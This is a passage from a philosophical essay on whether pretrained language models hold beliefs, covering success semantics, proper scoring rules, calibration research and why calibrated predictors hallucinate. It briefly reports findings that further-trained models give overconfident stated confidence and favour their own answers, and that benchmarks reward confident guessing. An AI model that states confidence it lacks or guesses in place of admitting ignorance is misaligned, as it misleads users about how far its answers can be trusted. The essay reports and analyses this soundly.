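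In ordinary text, this would help only if false statements tend to occur together. Ravfogel and colleagues tested this on news articles in which annotators had marked whether each event mentioned had happened. Two events from the same article were both marked as not having happened about twice as often as expected by chance. This is only indirect support, because an article can correctly report that something didn't happen. They also found that false statements early in a text affect the later predictions of full-sized pretrained models, as they would if the models were estimating the writer's reliability.

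### The fact, or what careful writers say

The common factor might instead be a belief about what careful writers say. In most of the rows above, replacing "Canberra is the capital" with "careful writers call Canberra the capital" would give equally good predictions. The experiment by Ravfogel and colleagues can't be used to tell which belief is the common factor, because in their artificial data the "true" attribute is by definition the one that most often follows a subject. Their networks distinguish what the training data usually contains from what it rarely contains.

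To decide between the candidates, we need cases in which one holds and the other doesn't.

| What happens | Is Canberra the capital? | Do careful writers call it the capital? | Does predicting "Canberra" succeed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The capital moves, but nobody has written about it yet | No | Yes | Yes |
| The capital stays, but careful writers start to name Sydney | Yes | No | No |
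| The capital moves, and new texts report it | No | No | No |

In every row, success depends on what careful writers say. The last row also counts against Hattiangadi and Schoubye's exact wording. A model's training data doesn't change after training, so a belief about correlations in that data would still be true after the move, even though the model now makes bad predictions about new texts. Their wording is right if we count only predictions made during training, but if we also count later ones, the belief's content has to be about how people write now.

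For capital cities, the situation in the second row would last a few hours at most, but careful writers can share a mistake for decades. Most geologists in 1950 denied that the continents move, so a model trained on that year's textbooks would predict them best by continuing as if the continents stayed still. If the model's state is about the world, the model has a false belief. Success semantics explains a belief's falsity by the failures it would lead to, but this belief would never make a prediction about those textbooks fail. If the state is about what geologists write, it is true, and the predictions succeed as they should.

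A defender of world content can reply that many texts depend on a fact without anybody stating it. The novelist in the fourth example may never have thought about which city is the capital. News reports, flight timetables and lists of government jobs also depend on which city it is. Some texts, such as the log of a tide gauge, hardly have a writer, and it would be odd to explain the numbers in the log by what careful writers say about the tide. To cover all these texts, the text reading needs a long list of patterns that have little in common except the fact that produced them.

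Søgaard describes evidence that points the same way. Language models arrange their representations of words much as vision models arrange their representations of the corresponding images, closely enough that researchers can match one set to the other. A vision model trained on photographs didn't learn from what careful writers say, so the most obvious thing it shares with a language model is the world that both the photographs and the texts came from. Søgaard calls this only a weak kind of reference, because it relates the model's states to other representations and not directly to things.

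None of this changes what follows from Whyte's principle in its strict form. If the tide gauge was broken, the model does best by predicting the faulty numbers. But the strict form is too demanding even for people, and Blackburn's version requires only that the thing represented help explain a success that was no accident. The fact that Canberra is the capital helps explain why a model predicts answer keys, map captions and novels so well. What people write explains it too, and Blackburn's version doesn't clearly settle which of the two the belief is about. The view that it is about the fact is most plausible when the fact affects texts in many independent ways, and least plausible when a claim gets into texts only because people repeat it.

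Theories that derive content from a state's function face the same choice. Millière and Buckner think that, on the face of it, next-token prediction is the wrong kind of objective to give a model's states the function of tracking things outside language. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that training selects for states that track the world, because tracking it improves predictions. Biology offers a good precedent for a means having its own function. Hearts evolved because they helped animals reproduce, but their function is to pump blood. It remains to be shown that language models predict text by tracking the capital rather than what people write about it.

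### Popular errors

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) is a well-known early test of how models handle claims that spread by repetition. Lin, Hilton and Evans wrote 817 questions that some people answer falsely because of a misconception. They wanted to elicit what they call imitative falsehoods, which are false answers that a model gives because such answers are common in text like its training data. Their main tests used models from before chatbots were widespread, including GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020.

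The best model answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for a person with internet access. Larger models generally did worse than smaller ones. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest version of GPT-3 gave a true but unhelpful answer about no longer being able to see anything, while the largest answered that you will have seven years of bad luck. In another family of models, the largest was 17% less truthful than a model one-sixtieth its size.

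Lin and colleagues tested some of their questions on the largest version of GPT-3 and discarded those it consistently got right, which left 437. They added another 380 without testing them. The 58% therefore doesn't measure how often GPT-3 was wrong in general. But the selection can't easily explain why larger models also did worse in model families that weren't used to choose the questions.

Lin and colleagues contrast these answers with an ordinary mistake. When they asked GPT-3 for 1241 × 123, it answered "14812" instead of 152,643 because it had failed to learn a pattern in its training data. A better predictor would make fewer mistakes like this, but a better predictor of careless text would repeat the superstition about mirrors more often. If accurate prediction counts as success, the wrong product is a failure, while the answer that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck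 may be a success, even though both answers are false.

This shows that a model can imitate text well and still say false things, but the models may still have had a state that tracked the truth about mirrors. The correct answers were in reliable public sources such as Wikipedia, so a model could have learned both what careful people write and what superstitious people write, and then continued a question in the more common way when it had no other context. We might test this by asking the model to continue a more careful kind of text. Lin and colleagues found that GPT-3 became more truthful when the prompt encouraged truthful answers, but the share of answers that were both true and informative hardly changed. The model seems to have avoided false answers mostly by giving noncommittal ones more often.

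More recent work has looked for signs of truth in models' internal states instead of their answers, with mixed results. Ravfogel and colleagues cite several studies in which a probe that separates true from false statements on some topics also works on others. In a 2024 experiment that Millière and Buckner summarise, Levinstein and Herrmann trained such probes and tested them on the negations of the same statements. The probes did worse than chance. They may have learned to recognise something like "a simple, positive sentence found on Wikipedia". Such a probe would label "Canberra is the capital of Australia" true but might label "Sydney is not the capital of Australia" false, because people have less reason to write the second sentence, though it is equally true. These experiments don't identify a state that tracks the truth as opposed to what reliable texts contain, but the failure is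 in the probes, and a better probe might find a state that handles negation.

### What a "belief state" is

Some researchers already use "belief" for something they have found inside language models. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) borrows the term "belief state" from the mathematical theory of prediction. The paper illustrates it with a process that cycles through three hidden states in a fixed order. The process outputs 0 in state A, 1 in state B, and 0 or 1 at random in state C. An observer who knows these rules but not the current state can work out the state from the output.

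1. At first the observer gives A, B and C a probability of 1/3 each.
2. The process writes 1. It can't have been in A. It would always write 1 in B, but only half the time in C, so B is twice as likely as C. The process has since moved on, so it is now in C with probability 2/3 and in A with probability 1/3.
3. The process writes another 1. It can't have done this in A, so it must have been in C. It is now certainly in A and will write 0 next.

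The belief state is the set of probabilities the observer assigns to A, B and C after each step. Two different belief states can give the same prediction for the next token. If the process starts by writing 01, it must now be in C. If it starts by writing 10, it is equally likely to be in A or B. In both cases the next token is equally likely to be 0 or 1. But the token after that is certain to be 0 in the first case and has a one in four chance of being 0 in the second. A good predictor therefore has to distinguish the two cases even before the difference affects the next token.

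Shai and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of network used for most language models, on the output of hidden processes like this one. They calculated the ideal observer's belief state for each sequence and looked for a linear rule that would recover it from the network's activations. For one process, the possible belief states form a fractal when plotted in a triangle, and the rule recovered this fractal from the activations. When the researchers shuffled the belief states so that they no longer matched their sequences, the fractal disappeared.

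A second process has 36 possible belief states, many of which give the same prediction for the next token. The network also represented these states differently. The distances between its internal states matched the distances between belief states (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match) much more closely than they matched the differences between next-token predictions (R² = 0.31).

So a network that learns only to predict the next token can represent more than the next token. Goldstein and Levinstein take this result as evidence that language models can connect symbols to an underlying reality that they have no senses to observe, which is more than the experiment supports. State C is only a condition in which the process will write a random digit, then a 0, then a 1. Shai and colleagues point out that infinitely many hidden processes can produce the same stream of tokens. They expect a network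 to learn the simplest of these, which amounts to learning how likely every possible future sequence is. These probabilities are still about text, but they cover all the text to come and not just the next token.

The result also holds, with some qualifications, for full-sized models. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026), Balcells, Lee and colleagues gave six openly available language models long strings of letters from 40 hidden processes, most of them invented for the study. They recovered the belief states from the activations with a peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99. When they replaced the part of the activations that encoded one belief state with the values for another, the model's prediction changed to match. But a belief state includes a prediction for the next token, and that part alone might have caused the change. It is still unknown whether the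 rest of the belief state affects later predictions.

*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) used text closer to ordinary language. Jerpelea had one model write the text while nudging its activations in one of eight directions, and changed the direction every 20 tokens or so. A second model learned to predict this text. A probe on the second model's activations could identify the current direction 58% of the time, compared with 76% for an ideal observer who knew exactly how the nudging worked.

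This hidden variable was a real cause of the text and lay outside it, but the text was not about it. A passage might describe a computer game while the model that wrote it was being pushed in an unrelated direction, much as a letter about the weather can reveal that its writer was tired. A model that tracks the causes of a text may therefore represent how the text was written but not what it describes.

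Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine a community that speaks English*, a language with the same grammar as English but entirely different meanings, and whose texts have exactly the same statistical properties as ours. A model trained on those texts would end up with the same internal numbers and give the same outputs as one trained on ours. They conclude that a model's outputs are not sensitive to what words mean.

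This doesn't follow on every theory of content. Many philosophers hold that two people with identical brains can have beliefs about different things if they live in different surroundings, so two identical models might also have states with different contents. Success semantics can explain why this happens with people. A child who grew up among speakers of English* would reach for different things when she heard the same words, and her success would depend on different things being there. But a pretrained model succeeds in either community if the tokens it predicts come next. On Whyte's principle, its states therefore have the same content in both, and this content can't be what the sentences mean in either.

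## Does the training loss reward accurate belief?

A pretrained model gives every possible next token a probability, so if it has beliefs, they come in degrees, which philosophers call credences. A credence of 0.7 that it will rain can be more or less accurate, though it isn't true or false, and cross-entropy loss is one way to measure this accuracy. Perhaps a model can therefore succeed without acting, by having accurate credences.

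### Why the true probability is the best report

Suppose that in a certain kind of passage the next token is "left" 70% of the time and "right" 30% of the time. The table gives the loss in nats, where the loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token.

| Probability given to "left" | Loss if "left" follows | Loss if "right" follows | Average loss |
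|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 0.7 | 0.357 | 1.204 | 0.611 |
| 0.9 | 0.105 | 2.303 | 0.765 |

A model that reports 0.9 usually has a lower loss than the other two, but its loss is so high when "right" follows that its average loss is the highest of the three.

The same holds for any number of tokens. Let pᵢ be the true probability of token i, given what the model can see, and let qᵢ be the probability the model reports. The average loss splits into two parts:

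−Σ pᵢ ln qᵢ = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ + Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ)

The first part is the entropy, which measures how unpredictable the text is and doesn't depend on the report. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the report from the truth. To show that it is never negative, we use the fact that ln x ≤ x − 1, with equality only when x = 1. Adding up over the tokens that can occur,

Σ pᵢ ln(qᵢ/pᵢ) ≤ Σ pᵢ(qᵢ/pᵢ − 1) = Σ qᵢ − Σ pᵢ ≤ 0.

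The left-hand side is minus the divergence, so the divergence is at least zero. It is zero only if every qᵢ equals pᵢ. In the example, the entropy is 0.611, and the divergence is 0.082 for the report of 0.5 and 0.154 for the report of 0.9.

This makes cross-entropy loss a strictly proper scoring rule, which means that reporting the true probabilities gives a better expected score than any other report. Some natural measures of accuracy don't have this property. Suppose the penalty were the distance between the reported probability and the outcome. If a model reported a probability of q for "left", its penalty would be 1 − q if "left" followed and q if it didn't. When the true probability of "left" is 0.7, the average penalty is 0.7(1 − q) + 0.3q = 0.7 − 0.4q. This is lowest when q = 1, so a model trained on that penalty would learn to report 1 instead of 0.7.

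Levinstein (2017), in *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility*, gives a worse case. Somebody draws a ball at random from an urn that holds one red, one green and one blue ball. Under the distance penalty, a person with a credence of 1/3 in each colour gets a total penalty of 4/3, while a person with a credence of 0 in each colour gets a penalty of 1. The second person is sure that no colour will come up, but gets the lower penalty whichever ball it is.

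### Is accuracy a kind of success?

Accuracy-first epistemology is the view that accuracy is the only thing that makes credences good as credences. James Joyce began the programme in a 1998 paper, and Richard Pettigrew developed it in a 2016 book. They wanted to explain why credences should obey the laws of probability. The older explanation was that somebody whose credences break these laws will accept a set of bets that loses money whatever happens, but Joyce wanted one that didn't mention money. According to *Epistemic Decision Theory's Reckoning*, he intended his conditions on measures of accuracy to be independent of anybody's preferences.

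Suppose I have a credence of 0.6 that it will rain and also 0.6 that it won't. If we measure inaccuracy by adding up the squared errors, I score 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52 whether or not it rains. With credences of 0.5 and 0.5, I would have scored 0.50 either way, which is closer to the truth. Joyce showed that whenever someone's credences break the laws of probability, some other set of credences would be closer to the truth whatever happens. The result requires a strictly proper score.

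Success semantics uses success to work out what a state is about. Accuracy can't be used this way, because we can't tell whether a credence is accurate until we know what it is about. A state of strength 0.9 is accurate on a wet day if it is about rain, but not if it is about sunshine. In contrast, when the walker drinks from her flask, we can see whether her thirst goes away before we have decided what she believed. If we replace the satisfaction of desires like thirst with accuracy, Whyte's principle becomes the claim that a belief is about whatever has to hold for it to be accurate, which doesn't help us find out what the belief is about. This is a problem for defenders of beliefs in pretrained models, who might otherwise count accuracy as success because it requires no body and no practical desire.

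Pretraining partly avoids this circle because the developers decide in advance which number in the output belongs to which token. The algorithm can therefore calculate the loss without anyone knowing what the model's internal states are about. This provides an independent measure of the outputs' success, but it doesn't show what the internal states represent.

In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) give a different argument against beliefs in pretrained models. They grant that a model's states may represent the world. But they argue that a belief is defective if it is false, whereas a state in a pretrained model is defective only if it makes the model fit its data worse. A false but simple picture of the world that helped the model predict text would not be defective by that standard. They conclude that a pretrained model's states aren't beliefs,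 although further training that rewards truthful answers could make them beliefs.

The argument is strong if we grant, as they do, that the states are about the world. It is much weaker if the states are about text, because then a state that fits the text is also accurate. So accuracy could be the standard for a pretrained model's states, but most plausibly if those states are beliefs about which words come next.

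### Every proper score is an average of bets

Levinstein thinks that accuracy-first epistemology doesn't explain why only proper scores should count as measures of accuracy, or which of the many proper scores to use. He bases his answer on practical decisions, using a theorem that the statistician Mark Schervish proved in 1989.

His example is Alice, who is deciding whether to take an umbrella. If it rains, she loses 1 unit of happiness with the umbrella and 4 without it. If it stays dry, she loses 2 with the umbrella, because she has to carry it, and nothing without it. She should therefore take it if her credence in rain is above 0.4, so she does the same thing whether her credence is 0.5 or 0.95.

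We can think of any such choice as an offer to buy a ticket at a price q, where the ticket pays 1 if the event happens. Someone who wants to do well on average buys when her credence is above q. (For Alice's umbrella, q is 0.4.) She misses a profit of 1 − q if she doesn't buy and the event happens, and she loses q if she buys and it doesn't.

Now suppose she doesn't know which price she will face. She can rate a credence of x by averaging its losses over all possible prices, with a weight m(q) for how likely each price is and how much is at stake. If the event happens, she misses out on every ticket priced above x. If it doesn't, she has wasted her money on every ticket priced below x. Her two losses are

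- if it happens: ∫ from x to 1 of (1 − q) m(q) dq
- if it doesn't: ∫ from 0 to x of q m(q) dq

By Schervish's theorem, every choice of weights gives a proper scoring rule, and essentially every proper rule comes from some choice of weights. The rule is strictly proper if the weight is positive at almost every price. Equal weights give the squared error. If m(q) = 1/(q(1 − q)), the first integral becomes the integral of 1/q, which is −ln x, and the second becomes −ln(1 − x). Together, these give the cross-entropy loss for an event that either happens or doesn't.

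The theorem expresses the divergence as a total of betting losses. In the earlier example, the true probability was 0.7, and reporting 0.9 raised the expected loss by 0.154 nats. Somebody with a credence of 0.9 buys every ticket that somebody with a credence of 0.7 would buy, plus those priced between 0.7 and 0.9. Each extra ticket, priced at q, loses her q − 0.7 on average. With the logarithmic weights, these losses add up to the same 0.154.

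A language model chooses among many thousands of tokens, but we can break its prediction into yes-or-no questions. Suppose it gives "right" a probability of 0.5 and "left" 0.2, and "left" comes next. The first question is whether the next token is "right". The model gives "no" a probability of 0.5, and "no" is correct, so this question adds −ln 0.5 = 0.693 to the loss. The second question is whether the token is "left", given that it isn't "right". The model's probability for "yes" is now 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, and "yes" is correct, so this question adds −ln 0.4 = 0.916. The total is 1.609, the same as −ln 0.2. The whole training loss is therefore equivalent to the sum of the losses on an enormous number of yes-or-no predictions.

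The training loss gives heavy weight to bets that a person would not worry about. The logarithmic weight is 4 at a price of 0.5 but about 1,000 at a price of 0.001, so the loss depends heavily on getting very small probabilities right. Levinstein points out that a credence of 1 in 100 that your house will burn down calls for very different insurance from a credence of 1 in 10,000, but it makes no practical difference whether the chance is one in a million or one in ten million.

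### Gambling on English

Gambling connects the logarithm to success even more directly. In 1956 John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, considered a gambler who divides all his money among the possible outcomes in every round. Suppose two horses race each other repeatedly, the first wins 70% of the time, and the bookmaker pays back double the stake on the winner. If the gambler puts a fraction b of his money on the winning horse, he ends the race with 2b times what he had. The logarithm of his wealth changes by ln 2 + ln b, which is ln 2 minus the log loss.

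So the gambler who bets in the proportions 0.7 and 0.3 gains 0.693 − 0.611 = 0.082 nats per race on average, and his money grows by about 8.6% a race in the long run. The gambler who splits his money equally breaks even. The gambler who puts 90% on the better horse loses about 7% a race, even though he is right about which horse is better. A gambler's returns here depend on how strongly he believes something, not only on whether he believes it.

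In 1978 Thomas Cover and Roger King used this to measure the unpredictability of English. They asked people to bet on the next character of a text, which could be any of the 26 letters or a space. A correct bet paid 27 times the stake. The faster a good gambler's money grows, the more predictable the text must be. They estimated the entropy at about 1.3 bits per character, compared with 4.75 bits if all 27 characters were equally likely. At that rate, a gambler's imaginary money grows about elevenfold with each character.

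A language model in pretraining solves the same problem with tokens instead of letters, and we can score it in the same way. But its bets come about differently. Cover and King's subjects had agreed to play, knew the odds and could have held back their money. If one of them put most of her capital on "u" after a "q", her belief about English and her wish to win together caused the bet, as Whyte's principle requires. A pretrained model can't decline a bet or carry its winnings into the next round, and its probabilities are bets only because someone chose to score them with a logarithm.

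A good score is not enough to show that a predictor has beliefs. Suppose we count how often each letter follows each other letter in a library's books and put the frequencies in a 26-by-26 table. By the proof above, no other entries would give the table a lower cross-entropy loss on those books. But nobody thinks the table believes that "u" usually follows "q". Levinstein begins with an agent who already has credences and preferences, and shows how she should value her credences. Neither his argument nor the proof of propriety shows that a function that scores well must belong to an agent.

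### Degrees of belief are a problem for success semantics

Even for an agent with desires, success semantics has trouble with credences. Tang (2014), in *Intentionality and Partial Belief*, imagines a creature with a credence of 0.7 that there is food to its right. It goes left anyway, because any food on the left would be much more nutritious. If it finds food there, its action succeeds because there was no food on the right, so the action's success condition is the opposite of what the credence is about.

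Whyte saw this problem and proposed that the content of a partial belief is whatever would make the resulting actions succeed if it were a full belief. Tang first objects that a credence of 0.7 couldn't have been a full belief, since it would then have been a different state. This isn't very convincing if we can identify the state another way, such as by the neurons or activations involved, and ask what would happen if it had a stronger effect. Tang's second objection is harder to answer. To know which full belief the state would have become, we already need to know what it is about, which is what the theory was supposed to explain.

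In a language model, the output "left" would be at full strength if its probability were 1. But when an internal state affects thousands of outputs, making some more likely and others less likely, we would have to interpret the state before we could say what full strength would be.

Tang also considers defining a state's content by frequencies. On this proposal, a state with a strength of 0.7 is about whatever is true in 70% of the cases where the creature is in that state under normal conditions. His counterexample is a coin that has either two heads or two tails. If I don't know which, my credence in heads should be 0.5. But if the coin has two heads, it lands heads in every case where I have this credence.

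One could answer that we should count all the situations in which I would be equally ignorant, including those with two-tailed coins. That would help with the coin, but too many things are true 70% of the time for frequency to determine what a credence is about. If it rains on 70% of the days when I am in a certain state, my neighbour may also be at home on 70% of them. Once we know a credence's content, a matching frequency can show that the credence is well adjusted.

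Tang is more sympathetic to theories that attribute credences and desires together, choosing whichever combination makes the best sense of what somebody does. This approach goes back to Ramsey's *Truth and Probability* (1926), which came a year before he wrote about the chicken. He wrote that it isn't enlightening to be told we should believe something to the extent of two-thirds unless we know what such a belief would be. He proposed measuring partial beliefs by the choices they lead to, especially among bets. But this requires an agent with preferences among outcomes, and a pretrained model's loss doesn't provide those preferences.

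### Calibration before and after further training

A predictor is well calibrated if its probabilities match the frequencies, so about 70% of the answers to which it gives a 70% probability are right. A predictor can be well calibrated without knowing much. If it rains on 70% of days in some place, a forecaster there who announces a 70% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but knows nothing specific to that day's weather.

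Early results suggested that pretrained models are well calibrated, at least on multiple-choice questions. Researchers at Anthropic reported this in 2022, and OpenAI found the same for GPT-4 in 2023. OpenAI's charts, reprinted in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), show that GPT-4's probabilities for the options A, B, C and D matched its accuracy closely before reinforcement learning but not afterwards.

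Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. Suppose a model is right only 60% of the time when it is 70% confident of an answer. It could lower its loss by giving slightly less probability to that answer in all such cases. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense if and only if no adjustment of this kind would reduce its loss. They then assume, without proof, that pretraining has already made the adjustments that are easy for a model to learn. This is plausible because training consists of small adjustments that lower the loss.

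Their theory covers the meaning of an answer as well as its wording. A model may answer a question about the capital of France with "Paris", "It's Paris" or a full sentence, so the probability of any one token is a poor measure of its confidence in the answer. The researchers sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped those that meant the same, and used the largest group's share of the answers as the model's confidence. In more than 650 experiments on trivia and mathematics questions, pretrained models, even those with fewer than a billion parameters, were nearly always well calibrated when they answered directly, whether in one word or in a sentence.

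To be calibrated in this way, a model has to represent how likely it is to give an answer that means "Paris" before it has settled on the wording. This is closer to a credence than the probability of a single word is, because it doesn't depend on how the model will phrase its answer. When models wrote out their reasoning on mathematics problems first, and so couldn't tell in advance what they would answer, they were no longer well calibrated, as the theory predicts. Pretrained models were then underconfident, because their most common answer was almost always right but they gave it in a smaller share of the 50 attempts than its accuracy would justify.

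Further training usually makes calibration worse. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of one model. The pretrained version and a version trained further on example conversations had both learned from cross-entropy loss, and both were fairly well calibrated. A third version had also been trained on comparisons between better and worse answers, which doesn't use a proper scoring rule, and its calibration was much worse.

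In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) found the same pattern in six newer models. They measured expected calibration error on multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. To calculate it, they sorted the probabilities into ten bands, took the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band, and averaged the gaps, giving fuller bands more weight.

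| Model | Pretrained | After further training | After further training, in chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 (4B) | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 (30B) | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

All six models answered more questions correctly after the further training, so they hadn't simply become worse at the task.

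Training may instead have changed what the probabilities represent. Suppose a model's evidence makes option B 70% likely and option C 30% likely, and training gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Answering B 70% of the time and C 30% of the time gives an average reward of 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, while always answering B gives 0.70. So training will push the probability of B towards 1, just as the distance penalty did. After such training, a probability of 0.99 for B may mean only that the model's policy is to answer B, not that it is 99% sure.

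This affects Hofweber and colleagues' proposal to read a language model's credences directly from its next-token probabilities. They hold that it is further training that can give a model beliefs, but such training can also turn these probabilities from forecasts of the next token into choices about what to write. Poor calibration alone would not be an objection, since people are overconfident too and still have credences.

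Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked models to state their confidence as a percentage, and the answers were even less reliable. The pretrained version of the larger Gemma model had a calibration error of 0.52 when it stated a percentage, compared with 0.04 when the researchers used the probability it gave to the word "true". This isn't very surprising, because pretraining scores the probabilities a model gives to words. It doesn't penalize a model for writing "90%" about an answer that is right half the time, as long as people write such things.

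The further-trained models were also more confident in an answer when the researchers presented it as the model's own than when they presented the same answer as the user's. The difference averaged 16 percentage points for the probability of "true" and 27 points when the models chose from a scale from "very low" to "very high".

Reinforcement learning on mathematics has similar effects. According to *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026), right-or-wrong rewards are known to worsen calibration and make models state more falsehoods. Developers can add a proper scoring rule to the reward, as *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) describes, but this doesn't always work. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a model trained with such rewards had a 39.1% lower success rate on a harder set of problems than on an easier one,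 but its average stated confidence was only 9.7% lower.

### Why an accurate predictor says false things

Pretrained models often make things up even though their probabilities are well calibrated. Kalai and colleagues argue that these two facts are connected, and that a well-calibrated model would state falsehoods even if everything in its training data were true.

They compare generating statements with the easier task of judging them. Let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible errors, with |V| and |E| members. Their test is half valid statements, drawn as often as they occur in the training text, and half errors, drawn at random from E. A statement is classified as valid if the language model gives it a probability above 1/|E|.

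1. Suppose a fraction a of the errors pass as valid. The model gives each of them a probability above 1/|E|, so it generates one of these errors with a probability of at least a.
2. Suppose a fraction b of the true statements fail. If the model is calibrated at this threshold, the statements it puts below the threshold also have a total probability of b when it generates text. Valid statements can account for at most |V|/|E| of this, because there are only |V| of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest is errors.
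3. The model therefore generates errors with a probability of at least a + b − |V|/|E|. As half the test consists of errors and half of true statements, its rate of mistakes in sorting is (a + b)/2.

If we write δ for any miscalibration at the threshold, the result is

rate of generated errors ≥ 2 × (rate of sorting mistakes) − |V|/|E| − δ.

There are 365 possible statements of a person's birthday, one true and 364 false. A model with no information about the birthday gives each a probability of 1/365. This is below the threshold of 1/364, so the model classifies them all as errors and is wrong about the true statement, which makes up half the test. The formula then gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%. This matches the actual error rate, since a date picked at random is wrong 364 times out of 365.

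Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can only learn them by coming across them. The share of birthdays that appear exactly once in the training data is a good estimate of how often a new one will be unfamiliar. (Alan Turing devised this estimate for a different purpose.) So if 20% of the birthday facts in the data appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) had already proved a version of this for statements a model makes without being asked a question.

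A model could avoid these errors by always writing "I don't know". But it would then predict biographies and obituaries badly, since they give dates, and its cross-entropy loss would be very high. Kalai and colleagues therefore don't think that every language model must make false statements, but we should expect them from a model that has only learned to predict.

A model that gives each date a probability of 1/365 has done as well as anyone could with no information. If we treat these probabilities as credences, they contain no mistake. A false statement appears because a program picks one of the dates and prints it in the same confident style as the biographies the model learned from. So a false sentence from a pretrained model is weak evidence of a false belief, even if we assume the model has beliefs.

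Later training could teach models to admit ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage it. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave full credit for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". They propose telling the model that a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is a stated threshold. Answering then has a positive expected score only if the chance of being right is above t. With t = 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points.

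This is one of Schervish's tickets, offered at the price t. If we multiply the scores by 1 − t, a right answer gains 1 − t and a wrong one loses t. The ordinary test is the same ticket at a price of zero, so everybody should buy it, however little they know. A model trained to do well on that test has reason to name a birthday even if it gives that date a probability of only 1/365.

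## Does a pretrained model want anything?

Success semantics, like Ramsey's method of measuring beliefs by bets, requires an agent that wants something. Without a desire, an action has nothing to fulfill, so Whyte's principle doesn't apply.

Under Whyte's principle, the content of a model's internal state also depends on what the model wants. Suppose a pretrained model is continuing a guidebook, and some internal state makes "Canberra" likely. If the model wants to predict the next word, the state is about the next word. If it wants what the guidebook's author wanted, which was to send visitors to the right city, the state is about the city. If it wants nothing, the state has no content.

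### How a desire gets its object

We have assumed that the walker with the flask wants water, but someone could insist that she wants petrol and believes the flask contains it. Either description would explain why she lifts the flask, and on either one her desire would be satisfied if her belief were true. Papineau (1993), in *The Teleological Theory of Representation*, compares this to a single equation with two unknowns. A theory that derives beliefs from desires needs an independent way to identify at least some of the desires.

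Whyte offered one in "The Normal Rewards of Success" (1991). He started from Bertrand Russell's idea that a desire is for whatever makes it go away. This can't be quite right, because a disgusting video may put an end to somebody's hunger, and she wasn't hungry for a video. Shojaeenejad illustrates Whyte's solution with a restaurant that is open all night. If she orders a meal there, her hunger goes away, and she also becomes more likely to order from the same place when she is next hungry at midnight. The video has only the first effect. So a simple desire is for a certain outcome if the outcome would

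1. stop the desire from influencing what she does, and
2. make her more likely, when she next has the desire, to repeat what led to the outcome.

She need never have had the experience, as long as it would have these effects.

Many desires fail this test. A desire to be cremated, for example, is fulfilled only after the person has died, so its fulfilment can't make them more likely to try it again. Whyte therefore proposed using the simple desires to work out the contents of some beliefs, then using those beliefs to work out the contents of further desires. Chandler (2006), in *Whyte on desire fulfilment conditions*, objects that this can't get started. Whyte's principle defines a belief's truth condition by *any* desire it might combine with, so we would need to know the contents of the further desires before we could work out the content of the belief. This is a good objection to taking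 the steps one at a time, but it is less serious if we solve for all the remaining contents together, holding the contents of the simple desires fixed.

A harder problem is that a person who wants cherries may be content with convincing imitations and go back to the same stall for more. By the test above, she wanted cherries or imitations. Whyte replied that we should ask what would still satisfy her if her senses were sharper, but sharper senses might also change what she wants. Shojaeenejad starts instead with desires for experiences, such as the taste of cherries, which the imitations do satisfy. On that version, a system without experiences may have no simple desires to start from.

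Papineau defines purpose by history instead. On his account, a thing has the purpose of doing something if it exists now because a process selected things that do it. The process may be evolution or learning, as when a pigeon learns to press a bar for food. A desire is a desire for whatever result it has the purpose of producing. His account of belief depends on his account of desire, because a belief has no characteristic result of its own. Its purpose is to help satisfy the desires it works with.

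### What gradient descent selects

In the earlier example, a model reads "The food is behind the" and gives "right" a probability of 0.5 and "left" 0.2, and the next word is "left". On Whyte's account, a desire for accurate predictions would be a state that an accurate prediction ends. But in a standard language model, the activations at one position don't depend on later text. They are the same whether the next word is "left" or "right", so neither outcome can end them.

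Training does strengthen something, but the process is closer to correction than to reward. The training algorithm, gradient descent, pushes the output score for "left" up in proportion to 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, and the score for "right" down in proportion to 0.5. Unlike the restaurant's customer, who becomes more likely to repeat her own action, the model becomes more likely to do what the writer did. The less probability the model gave the writer's word, the harder gradient descent pushes.

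Once training is over, a model's weights usually stay fixed, so no outcome would reinforce anything. A model can still adapt within a single text. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that models do better at many tasks after reading a few examples, and they count this as a way of changing one's mind. But this isn't reinforcement in Whyte's sense. A pretrained model that reads about a card player winning three hands by bluffing will expect another bluff, and it will also expect one if the player has lost three hands by bluffing and hasn't learned from it.

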